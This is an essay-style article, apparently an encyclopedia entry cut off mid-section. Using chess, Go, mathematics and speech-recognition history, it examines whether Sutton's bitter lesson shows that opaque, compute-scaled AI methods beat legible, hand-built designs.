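# The bitter lesson as evidence that opaque, scalable AI methods outcompete legible designs

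## What the bitter lesson says and the argument about transparency drawn from it

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence (AI), methods that exploit growing computing power have in the long run beaten methods that rely on what people know about the task. Richard Sutton named it in a two-page essay in March 2019. Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. He won the 2024 Turing Award. His essay has shaped how many AI researchers think about their work.

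Other writers have drawn a further conclusion from the bitter lesson. They argue that people could read and explain the older programs they made, but can't do the same with the large neural networks that replaced them. A developer who picks a design because people can understand it may therefore be repeating the mistake Sutton described, and may lose to a rival who doesn't care whether a design is understandable. If they are right, this is bad news for anyone hoping to make powerful AI safe by building it from parts that people can check. But their claim differs from Sutton's and needs premises he never argued for.

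### Sutton's essay

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws four observations from seventy years of AI research. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs. This always helps in the short term, and the researcher finds it satisfying. In the long run progress flattens out, and the built-in knowledge even hinders further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which is to scale up compute (the amount of calculation spent on training or running a system) through search and learning. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter for the researchers whose approach lost. When a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, most computer-chess researchers had been working on ways to use human understanding of the game, and they dismissed the result as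 "brute force".

Sutton's explanation is that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. This trend generalises Moore's law, which describes the shrinking of circuits on chips. Most researchers nonetheless work as if compute were constant, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to do better. But massively more compute becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.

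A toy calculation (not Sutton's) illustrates the mechanism and an assumption behind it. Suppose a hand-built design, whose designers supplied its knowledge or rules, starts 200 points ahead of its rival. If only the rival improves, gaining 50 points each time compute doubles, it catches up after four doublings. That takes eight years on a constant budget if the price of compute halves every two years. But if the hand-built design also gains 50 points per doubling, its lead never shrinks. Falling prices alone therefore don't produce Sutton's result; something must also keep the hand-built design from gaining as much from added compute.

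Sutton grants that using human knowledge and using compute need not conflict, but says that in practice they tend to, and he gives three reasons. Researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other. They also become psychologically committed to their approach. Finally, human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it less suited to exploiting compute. This last reason matters most for any argument about transparency, because it concerns the designs themselves rather than the habits of the people who make them.

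He singles out search and learning because they are the two general-purpose methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily". A search program tries possible continuations and compares where they lead, so a faster machine lets it examine more of them. A learning program adjusts itself using examples or games against itself, and a faster machine lets it process more of these, whereas better hardware doesn't add rules to a list written by an expert.

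Sutton ends the essay by arguing that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them, including simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. These belong to an outside world whose complexity is endless, so he thinks programmers should build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity. He wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

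Sutton repeated the thesis almost unchanged at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2026, judging by The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). The agent he is now trying to design should contain "nothing specific to the world", and he can imagine its core architecture fitting into about five pages of code. But he expects future textbook writers to concede that some good domain knowledge belongs in an AI system, and he left open whether some opposing approach will eventually supersede today's language models.

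Readers disagree about how much the essay claims. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) separates a "hard" reading, on which scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, on which approaches that relied on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that relied on computation. The soft reading describes the past, and one can accept it without predicting anything about the future. Critics have disputed the stronger versions since the essay appeared; the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019).

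### What Sutton does not discuss

Sutton's essay contrasts human knowledge with compute and doesn't discuss whether people can understand the systems that won. When he writes about human understanding in chess and Go, he means the researchers' understanding of the game, not of the program. His remark that minds are irredeemably complex comes closest to the subject, but it is advice about what to build in, and it doesn't imply that nobody can find out what a trained system has learned. Sutton even closes by complaining about a loss of insight, since building in our discoveries makes it "harder to see how the discovering process can be done".

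Sutton had come closer to the subject eighteen years earlier. In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) proposed that what an AI system can learn and keep up to date is limited by what it can check without human help. If people have to find the errors and unforeseen interactions, the system will stay brittle and no larger than "what people can monitor and understand themselves". His slogan was "Never program anything bigger than your head". Human understanding limits such a system because people have to maintain it. A system that checked and corrected its own knowledge would avoid this limit, and the 2001 argument does not rule out one that people could also read.

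### Legible, opaque, and two kinds of interpretability

Writers on machine learning use "interpretable" to mean several things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the term, and that such claims risked having a "quasi-scientific character". Four narrower terms are enough for the argument about transparency.

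A system is legible when people can follow how its parts produce its outputs. The standard example is a small decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. One branch might pick out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a reader can trace a patient's record from the top of the tree to the answer.

A system is opaque when people can inspect its parts but can't follow how those parts produce the outputs. This is different from secrecy. Anyone with an image-recognition network's file can print out its millions of internal numbers but still not know why it classified a particular photograph as a dog.

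A model is interpretable by design when its makers constrain it before or during training to make it legible. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of the decision trees in its experiments so that a person can understand the whole tree and calculate its output.

Post hoc interpretability is the attempt to work out what an already trained, opaque model computes. A saliency map does a little of this by marking the parts of an image that most affected the model's answer. Lipton points out that such an explanation can be useful without showing how the model works. He compares it to the reasons people give for their decisions, which may be informative but are unlikely to reveal the algorithm their brains ran.

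Lipton also distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the algorithm that trained it, and this distinction applies to Sutton's five pages of code. A programmer could read those pages in an afternoon and still not know what the agent learned with them. Legibility is a property of the finished system, and short, clean training code does not provide it.

### Who supplied the knowledge, and can people follow the system?

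These are separate questions, although people usually treat them as one when they describe the bitter lesson. Each has two answers, so there are four combinations, and real systems exist for all four.

| | People can follow it | People cannot follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Designers supplied the knowledge** | A chess program with a handful of written rules | A chess program with so many rules that they interact in unexpected ways |
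| **The system learned it from data** | Readable rules that software derived from pneumonia patients' records | A neural network trained to make the same predictions |

In his 2001 essay, the source of the chess examples, Sutton recalls that many early chess programs used rules that told them what kind of move to make in each kind of position. There turned out to be a great many kinds of position, and as programmers added rules, the rules began to interact in unexpected ways. The programs became unreliable and needed constant repair. A person could still read any one rule, but that was no longer enough to predict what the program would do. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the general point that when a model has a very large number of simple rules, nobody can work out its decision just by thinking it through. Lipton goes further and suggests that an unwieldy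 rule list or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. On this view, whether people can follow a system depends on its size rather than on whether a person wrote it.

The pneumonia examples come from a real project, described in the magazine Nautilus, to identify patients at low risk of complications so that hospitals could treat them as outpatients and save beds. The team tried several kinds of neural network, and also software that generated decision trees with readable rules. The networks were the most accurate. But when doctors looked at the rules, they found one that would send home pneumonia patients with asthma, who were at high risk of complications. Lipton explains that a model could learn this because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment, so fewer of them died. The pattern was real, but using it for triage would have been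 dangerous. Although the software had learned this rule from data, people could read it and see what was wrong. The networks may well have learned the same pattern, but nobody could have spotted it by reading their weights.

The case illustrates both why people want legible systems and why they might not get them, since the legible method was also less accurate. The mixed combinations also matter for the argument about transparency. If hand-built systems had always been legible and learned systems always opaque, it would be impossible to tell whether the hand-built systems kept losing because they were legible or because they were hand-built. The defeat of a rule base that nobody could follow is no evidence against legibility. Comparing a readable learned model with an unreadable one provides much better evidence, because both got their knowledge in the same way.

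### The inference

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, stated the argument briefly in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He wrote that AI researchers once tried to develop a working theory of cognition, failed, and mostly gave up. The field's leaders, he continued, have accepted the bitter lesson, which suggests that the fastest path to more powerful systems will probably remain "one that doesn't shed much light on how those systems work".

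Soares says in the same sentence that the lesson does not show there is nothing to learn about how AI systems solve problems internally. He argues that a network whose workings are a tangled mess is presumably inefficient and error-prone, and that researchers who untangled it would make it more capable as well as easier to direct. His claim is about speed. He seems to think that understanding would bring more power, but that scaling up without it brings power sooner.

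One commenter under the LessWrong copy of the post objected that Soares treats building networks and understanding minds as unrelated activities, as if a network were just a quantity of parameters, data and compute, and the details didn't matter to its builders. As a counterexample, the commenter cited the Wright brothers, who found that much of the accepted aerodynamics was wrong and collected their own measurements while making better gliders.

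Soares does not set the argument out in steps. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. General methods have repeatedly overtaken hand-built ones.
2. The designs that lost were legible, and the designs that won were opaque.
3. The cause of those defeats persists, and it will also defeat designs that developers choose for their transparency.
4. Developers who compete with one another adopt the more capable design.

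Conclusion: where developers compete, designs chosen because people can understand them will keep losing to opaque ones.

The conclusion is about designs, so someone could accept all of it and still hope that post hoc interpretability will let researchers understand opaque networks after training. The history in premises 1 and 2 supports the prediction in premise 3 but does not entail it. How strongly it does so depends on whether legibility contributed to the defeats.

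Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. The claim that general methods overtook hand-built ones needs historical evidence about what each program contained, what beat it, and how much human knowledge the winner used. Some winners combined general methods with human knowledge. Sutton himself noted in 2001 that Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, relied on a scoring function that people had tuned.

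Sutton classified these programs by where their knowledge came from, so his classification can't show whether the losers were legible and the winners opaque. That requires checking whether people could follow each system. Deep Blue is hard to classify on this question too. Each of its moves came from a tree of positions and scores, and an engineer could in principle trace any branch, but the whole tree was far too large for anyone to grasp.

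Two bodies of work bear on whether the same cause will defeat transparent designs. The first is theoretical and concerns whether a capable system is hard to follow because of the method that produced it or because the world it deals with is complicated. The second measures how much extra compute a model needs, or how much accuracy it loses, when it is interpretable by design. The trend in these measurements matters most. In the toy calculation above, a design that always needs twice the compute of its rival stays two years behind, and a developer with good reasons might accept that. If the multiple keeps growing as systems get larger, the design will lose to its rival, as the hand-built chess programs did.

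The claim that competing developers adopt the more capable design is about behaviour. Dan Hendrycks, for one, has defended it by analogy with natural selection. The evidence for judging it is what companies build and what their customers and governments will accept. Considerations other than accuracy have also mattered. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted factors, and cites interpretability as a reason. It is much less clear whether developers of the most powerful systems would make the same choice with rivals close behind them.

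## Chess, Go and mathematics

Two of Sutton's four examples are games, which provide the best measurements because programs can play each other thousands of times. Organisers turn the results into Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two players' ratings matters. A 100-point lead predicts that the stronger player will score about 64% of the available game points, and a 300-point lead predicts about 85%. The chess record is long enough to examine the source of a program's knowledge separately from whether people can read it. By 1997, programs that imitated human thinking had lost to programs that relied on compute. But people could still read how the winning program evaluated positions, and programs of that kind stayed at or near the top until 2020.

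### Chess before Deep Blue

In 1950 Claude Shannon described two ways for a machine to choose a chess move. It could examine every continuation to a fixed depth and score the resulting positions, or it could examine only the few continuations a good player would consider. The selective approach needs much more chess knowledge, and many researchers preferred it. The former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik spent years on Pioneer, a program meant to plan as he did. David Wilkins wrote PARADISE at Stanford in the late 1970s, using about 200 rules to recognise tactical patterns and turn them into plans. It could solve difficult combinations after looking at a few dozen or a few hundred positions, and a reader could follow the plan behind each answer. But it handled only tactical positions and did not play whole games.

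Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team behind the checkers program Chinook, writes that modelling human thought was much harder than programmers had expected and "generally resulted in poor performance". At the 1980 world computer championship, Belle, a machine with special circuits for generating and scoring positions, convincingly beat Chaos, one of the last strong programs that searched selectively, in a play-off.

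The programs that relied on search still needed some chess knowledge, because they could rarely search to the end of the game. They stopped after a certain number of moves and scored each position they reached with a formula called an evaluation function. Schaeffer says that for decades this was usually a simple weighted sum of easily identified features.

### Reading a score

An invented example illustrates how such a program decides. White can take a pawn or castle, and Black has two replies to each. The program looks at the four resulting positions and scores each from White's side, in units of one pawn:

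score = 1.0 × material + 0.1 × mobility + 0.5 × king shelter

Material is White's lead in pawns. Mobility is how many more moves White has than Black, and king shelter is how many more pawns stand in front of White's king than in front of Black's.

| White's move | Black's reply | Material | Mobility | King shelter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the pawn | Attack the king | +1 | −4 | −2 | 1.0 − 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.4 |
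| Take the pawn | Retreat | +1 | +2 | 0 | 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.0 = +1.2 |
| Castle | Develop a knight | 0 | +3 | 0 | 0.0 + 0.3 + 0.0 = +0.3 |
| Castle | Push a pawn | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0.0 + 0.1 + 0.5 = +0.6 |

Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so taking the pawn is worth −0.4, castling is worth +0.3, and the program castles. Anyone can see why. After the capture Black attacks the king, and the missing shelter lowers White's score by a full pawn and the loss of mobility lowers it by another 0.4. Someone who thinks the program plays too cautiously can also see what to change. If the weight on king shelter were 0.1 instead of 0.5, taking the pawn would be worth +0.4 and castling +0.2, and the program would take the pawn.

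Now suppose a neural network supplies the same four scores. The program still castles, and the tree still shows that the attack on the king refutes the capture. But there is no longer a term for king shelter, so the score doesn't show whether the position is bad because of the exposed king, the inactive pieces or both. To see how much one more pawn in front of the king would help, a programmer has to set up that position and run the network again. If the program plays too cautiously, there is no single weight to adjust.

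Stockfish, a free chess program written by volunteers, had both a hand-written evaluation function and a neural network for three years. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) reproduces its output for one position. The hand-written function had thirteen named terms. In the middlegame column, White gained 0.83 for mobility and lost 0.79 because of Black's passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop). The function's overall score gave White a one-pawn disadvantage, while the network gave White a 1.54-pawn advantage.

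The program could print only two subtotals for the network's figure, one for material and one for everything else, along with an estimated value for each piece. It estimated each value by removing the piece and evaluating the position again. This method, a small example of post hoc interpretability, showed that one of Black's pawns had a slightly negative value for Black, but it did not explain why.

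### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, worked like the program in the table. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu described it in their 2002 paper *Deep Blue*. The machine had 480 special-purpose chess chips and examined an average of 126 million positions per second in its longer searches during the match. Each chip could recognise about 8,000 patterns, from a piece on a particular square to complicated features of king safety, and added up their values. The team chose most of the patterns and values by hand, though it adjusted some values with automated tools. Grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions.

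Sutton credits Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov to search, but Hsu, the machine's chief designer, writes in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that speed was secondary to putting as much chess knowledge as possible onto the chip. The team wanted software to be able to modify that knowledge, so that they could change the weights if a weakness showed up during a match. This kind of repair is practical only when people know what each weight is for. The 1997 machine was faster and had more chess knowledge than the one that lost to Kasparov a year earlier, so its win doesn't show which improvement mattered more.

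Deep Blue relied much more on calculation than PARADISE did, even though it contained more hand-built knowledge. It was less legible only because its search tree was so large, and an engineer could still break down any score in the tree into named terms. Kasparov's defeat is therefore evidence that compute helps, but not that opaque evaluations beat legible ones.

### AlphaZero and Leela

That evidence arrived twenty years later, in December 2017, when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced AlphaZero. The program started with no chess knowledge beyond the rules and played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. From these games a neural network learned to estimate which moves were promising and who was likely to win, so AlphaZero used far less hand-built knowledge than earlier chess programs and was far less legible.

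In the full report (*Science*, 2018), AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest, a lead of about 52 Elo points. It examined about 60,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 60 million, so its advantage came from better evaluation rather than a larger search. An essay on Econlib, an economics site, argues that AlphaZero's success makes game-playing AI "a clean natural experiment" in favour of Sutton's thesis.

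The experiment was less clean than that, because the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware and it is hard to say what equal compute would have been. Later results were also much closer. Leela Chess Zero, an open version of AlphaZero built by volunteers, beat Stockfish in two 100-game superfinals, the matches that end each season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). The scores were 53.5 to 46.5 in 2019 and 52.5 to 47.5 in early 2020. Leela also won a 200-game final that spring by 106 to 94 (Doggers, 2020, *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*).

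But Stockfish won the next TCEC superfinal, in the summer of 2020, by 23 wins to 16, according to *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*. Its evaluation was still fully hand-written. Across the four superfinals that this version of Stockfish played against Leela, it scored 198 points to Leela's 202. So two and a half years after AlphaZero, on the hardware the organisers provided, a program with a readable evaluation was still about level with a self-taught program whose evaluation nobody could read.

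### Stockfish replaces its evaluation

Stockfish's developers gave up the readable evaluation anyway, because they found a better one to combine with their search. In August 2020 they added a neural network small enough to run on an ordinary processor. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that only parts of this network need recalculating after a typical move. Programmers first used the design, called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network" with the initials reversed), in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Stockfish's developers trained their network on millions of positions already scored by a search of moderate depth.

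With the network, Stockfish gained 92.8 Elo points over its hand-written evaluation in 60,000 fast games, and 89.5 points in 40,000 games with more time and more processor threads. It gained these points even though it could examine only half as many positions per second with the network, as Copeland noted at the time in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

This is a much better comparison than AlphaZero against Stockfish, because the search and the hardware stayed the same. It still does not isolate legibility, since the old evaluation was both hand-built and readable and the new one was neither. Experts had chosen the old evaluation's concepts, but automated testing had tuned it. *Deep Thought's eval tuning program* describes how the team behind Deep Blue's predecessor fitted its evaluation weights by least squares in 1988. Programmers had been combining machine-fitted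 weights with features that people could name for more than thirty years, whereas the network's features had no names. Of all the results in chess, this one gives the most support to the argument about transparency, because it suggests that restricting an evaluation to concepts people had thought of made it weaker.

The gap later widened. Pohl (2025), in *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, rated Stockfish 16 at 3779 with its network and 3484 with the hand-written evaluation, a difference of 295 points. His games start from deliberately unbalanced openings, which spread ratings out, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 2020 tests. The programmer Jörg Oster objected that the developers had by then tuned the search for the network, and that these changes might not help the old evaluation. Another participant in the discussion gave a figure that supports him. The same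 rating list put the last Stockfish designed around the hand-written evaluation at 3470, so three years of improvements to the search had added only about 14 points to the hand-written version. The developers had also stopped improving the old evaluation, which accounts for some of the 295 points.

Stockfish's developers removed the old evaluation in July 2023. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* explains that they did so because it made up roughly a quarter of the program's code and because their hope that it would lead to new inputs for the network or the search "did not materialize". Stockfish had still used it in lopsided positions, where its speed outweighed its inaccuracy. Removing it weakened the program by about 2 Elo points, which the developers accepted to avoid maintaining a component they no longer needed. Some users missed the old evaluation. In *Stockfish removes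 classical evaluation*, one wrote that a player could switch its individual terms on or off to make the program play at a lower level, and another complained that the network was a black box.

Stockfish's history doesn't fit Sutton's account, in which progress from built-in knowledge eventually flattens out. Its developers estimated that Stockfish 14, released in 2021, was at least 400 points stronger than Stockfish 7, a leading program of 2016, an average gain of about 80 points a year. For most of that time the evaluation was entirely hand-written, and the switch to a neural network initially added only about 90 points. The hand-built program seems to have improved steadily until a better-performing network replaced part of it.

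### The champion that kept its hand-written rules

Stockfish's search still relies on many hand-written rules about which moves to skip and how deeply to examine the rest. One rule lets the opponent make two moves in a row. If the position still looks good after that, the program stops examining that line. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250702-1641* (2025) records a simplification that removed one term from this rule's formula. The change was accepted only after 43,456 test games. People propose the rules and use a great deal of compute to test which ones to keep.

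Stockfish's developers have also returned to choosing some of the network's inputs by hand. For Stockfish 18, they added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and they measured a gain of up to 46 Elo points for the release as a whole. For Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, they removed redundant threat inputs and added others that describe pairs of pawns. That release gained up to 44 points. Both versions also learned from Leela, and for version 19 a strong Leela network rescored hundreds of billions of training positions. The strongest chess program therefore combines hand-written search rules and hand-chosen inputs with knowledge from a rival trained through self-play.

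This combination has done better in competition than Leela's purer approach. After adopting the network, Stockfish met Leela in nine more superfinals up to 2025 and won them all, with a combined score of 499 to 401. Stockfish won its twelfth title in a row in the 2026 season, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. It beat Reckless, a newcomer that also combines a small network with a conventional search, by 59 to 41. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* reported that Leela finished third in the qualifying division with 31 points, behind Stockfish with 35 and Reckless with 34. Leela was also last of six in semifinal standings from Chess.com's championship, which a user posted in January 2026 in *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments*.

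Leela is not far behind, though. It finished a point ahead of Stockfish 17 in TCEC Swiss 7 (Chessdom, *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7*), and in the 2026 qualifying division it scored half the points against Stockfish. Uri Blass, in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), discounted the qualifying result because the two had played so few games there. Leela also depends on graphics processors, and the user who posted the January standings estimated that it needed about €20,000 of hardware to match Stockfish on a €500 processor. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that hand-written search rules still save a lot of compute.

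Chess developers still supply a good deal of knowledge by hand, including inputs that mark threatened pieces, but this has not made the best programs legible again. People know what information the network receives from these inputs, but nobody can read how the network uses it to judge a position.

### Go

Search took much longer to work in Go than in chess, because a player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn and nobody could write a good evaluation function. Early programs used libraries of hand-written patterns and special routines for tasks such as capturing stones and surrounding territory. These programs were weak. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave Many Faces of Go, one of the best programs, a 29-stone head start and still won.

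From 2006, Go programs improved rapidly with Monte Carlo tree search. The program evaluates a position by playing it out to the end many times with largely random moves and counting who wins, rather than by using a formula. It then spends more of its time on the moves with the best results. In 2008 MoGo beat a professional player, Kim MyungWan, with a nine-stone head start, and by 2012 the program Zen had beaten Takemiya Masaki with four stones. These programs relied less on hand-built knowledge, although programmers soon added some back as small patterns that made the random games more sensible. The effect on legibility is harder to assess. A person could replay any of the games and check the count, but couldn't learn from a result such as "White won 540 games out of 1,000" why White's position is better.

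DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks to this search. One network was trained on about 30 million positions from human games to suggest moves, and another was trained to predict the winner. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, 4–1 in March 2016. Most of its knowledge was learned rather than programmed, but much of that knowledge came from human games, and AlphaGo still used hand-designed features. Legibility fell because the two networks now made most of the judgements.

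AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned only by playing itself, and its network took as input only the stones on the board and the recent moves. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. This second result is more informative because Master used the same learning method and network design but started from human games and kept the hand-designed features.

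| Program | Elo rating reported by DeepMind |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |

The last step, from AlphaGo Master to AlphaGo Zero, is very strong evidence for Sutton's thesis, because DeepMind removed human knowledge and the program became stronger. But it provides almost no evidence that opaque methods outcompete legible ones, because people couldn't read the networks of either program. AlphaGo Zero even had the simpler design, since it didn't use the hand-designed features and random games that Master still used.

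Go also shows what people lose when they can't read a system. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a very strong open-source program similar to AlphaZero. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, mostly by creating positions in which KataGo misjudged large circular groups of stones. A strong amateur then learned the technique and beat KataGo without a computer's help. The flaw had gone unnoticed through millions of games. With a hand-written evaluation, a programmer could at least have inspected a rule about the safety of groups.

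### Mathematics

In mathematics, unlike in games, a system can produce a proof that people can check without trusting the system. AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind presented in January 2024, produced such proofs. A hand-written engine deduced what followed from the known facts of a geometry problem. When the engine could not find a proof, a language model trained on 100 million synthetic examples suggested a new point or line to add to the diagram, and the engine tried again.

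On 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, the engine alone solved 14. It solved 18 when hand-written rules chose which points and lines to add, and 25 when the language model chose them. The hand-written engine contributed a lot, but a learned component was better than hand-written rules at choosing what to try, much as one had been in Stockfish's evaluation. People could follow every step of the finished proof, but they could not see why the model had suggested a particular point.

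AlphaProof followed in July 2024. It wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small program checks every step, and learned which steps to try by reinforcement learning in the style of AlphaZero. Together with a new version of AlphaGeometry, it solved four of that year's six Olympiad problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and the system took up to three days on some of them. AlphaProof used less hand-built mathematical knowledge than AlphaGeometry, but people had written Lean and its library of known results. Its search for proofs was more opaque, but the proofs could still be checked completely.

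A year later the formal language was gone. At the 2025 Olympiad, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, for 35 points and a gold-medal score. Both worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its own. Hand-built knowledge fell again, since neither company translated the problems into Lean or used a separate deduction engine. As systems, these models were less legible than AlphaGeometry. Their answers were easier for a mathematician to read than a Lean proof, but someone had to judge whether they were correct. (Whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it actually found the answer is a separate question.)

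By 2026 Lean was being used again, at least to certify results. On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, they include a new result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. OpenAI warns that the results without a formal proof could contain errors, and mathematicians have had almost no time to examine them.

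Lean lets mathematicians trust a proof without understanding the system that found it. This is close to what Sutton wanted in 2001, when he argued that a system must be able to verify its own knowledge. But a Lean proof guarantees only the formal statement, so a mathematician still has to check that the statement means what its author intended. The proof may also be too long or too strange for anyone to learn much from it. This kind of checking requires an exact standard of correctness, which most of the tasks people give to AI don't have.

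### The hybrid objection

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of pure deep learning, draws a different lesson from this history. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) he argued that DeepMind's game programs were not blank slates, because people had written the tree search by hand and chosen a network design suited to patterns on a board. He considers these programs hybrids that combine learning with symbols, which are explicit structures such as rules, trees and logical formulas. He said the same of AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof in 2024, with good reason, since both needed a formal system to carry out or check the steps.

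The usual reply is that the hand-built part keeps shrinking. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned to plan without being given the rules for its search and still matched AlphaZero at chess. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024) describes a DeepMind network that chose moves without searching and reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. The 2025 Olympiad results did not require the formal language that AlphaProof had needed a year earlier.

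The reply fits Go and mathematics better than chess. The network that played without search had learned from positions that Stockfish scored by searching, and it was much weaker than Stockfish. Stockfish's developers have been adding hand-chosen inputs, and it has won every recent TCEC season. If the hand-built part must always shrink as compute grows, it should be shrinking in programs tested as intensively as chess engines, but so far it isn't.

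Marcus's objection supports legible systems less than it may appear to. The readable parts that remain in these hybrids are mostly the search tree, which records what was tried, and the checker, which tests whether it is valid. In chess, Go and mathematics alike, networks now evaluate positions or select which steps to try. Adding symbols around those networks can make their outputs easier to check, but it does not make the networks' judgements readable.

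## Speech recognition and language

Speech recognition is Sutton's third example, and he thinks it led to statistics and computation dominating all work on language. Older programs for speech and text worked in stages, producing intermediate results that a linguist could read and correct, such as phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language), tables of word translations and sentence diagrams. Developers have since removed nearly all of these stages, and accuracy has risen greatly. But some of the biggest gains came from replacing parts that were already unreadable.

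### The American speech programme of 1971 to 1976

In 1971 the research agency of the US Department of Defense, now called DARPA, started a five-year programme to build machines that could understand connected speech, in which the speaker doesn't pause between words. A study committee set unusually specific targets. In a quiet room, a system had to understand many cooperative speakers who kept to a vocabulary of 1,000 words, an artificial grammar and a narrow topic. It had to misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences and take no more than a few times as long as the speech, on a computer that could execute 100 million instructions per second.

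Carnegie Mellon University developed two of the final systems, Hearsay-II and Harpy. Both answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts and had a vocabulary of 1,011 words.

Hearsay-II followed the same philosophy as the expert systems of the 1970s, which stored specialists' knowledge in a program. It had separate modules, each with one kind of expertise. One divided the sound into segments, another proposed syllables, and others proposed words or checked grammar. The modules communicated by writing hypotheses on a shared "blackboard", each with a credibility rating, and a scheduler chose which hypothesis to pursue next. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, works through one question, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", in 39 steps, so a reader can follow the whole process, including the mistakes. At one point the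 program was working on a possible sentence that began "are you". It predicted three possible next words, rejected "usually", and kept "regularly" and "always" with low ratings.

Harpy used much of the same knowledge but combined it before recognition began. A compiler turned the grammar into a network of permitted word sequences, then replaced each word with a graph of its possible pronunciations. It also applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. The finished network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. Each path through it represented one pronunciation of a permitted sentence. To recognise a sentence, Harpy compared the sound with the network one segment at a time and dropped every path that scored much worse than the best one so far. With this method, called beam search, Harpy typically had to check only about 3% of the nodes.

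| System | Developer | Test sentences | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Carnegie Mellon | 184 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | 22 | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 85 |
| HWIM | Bolt Beranek and Newman | 124 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC system | System Development Corporation | 54 | 76% | 92 |

Harpy was the only system that clearly met the targets. The other developers used different tasks and grammars, some of them much harder, so only the two Carnegie Mellon systems are directly comparable. Even that comparison involves small samples, since 9% of 22 sentences is two sentences. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* gives Hearsay-II a 16% error rate on about 100 sentences with Harpy's grammar. The programme steering committee's *Speech understanding systems* (1977) credits Harpy with 91% sentence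 accuracy, presumably by a stricter standard than whether the program understood the question.

### Did statistics win the competition?

Sutton describes the programme as a contest in which newer statistical methods, based on hidden Markov models, beat methods that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. He says the statistical methods did much more computation. Reports from the time don't support this account of the competition itself. The winner contained a hand-written grammar and hand-written pronunciation rules, and it used about a third as much computation as Hearsay-II.

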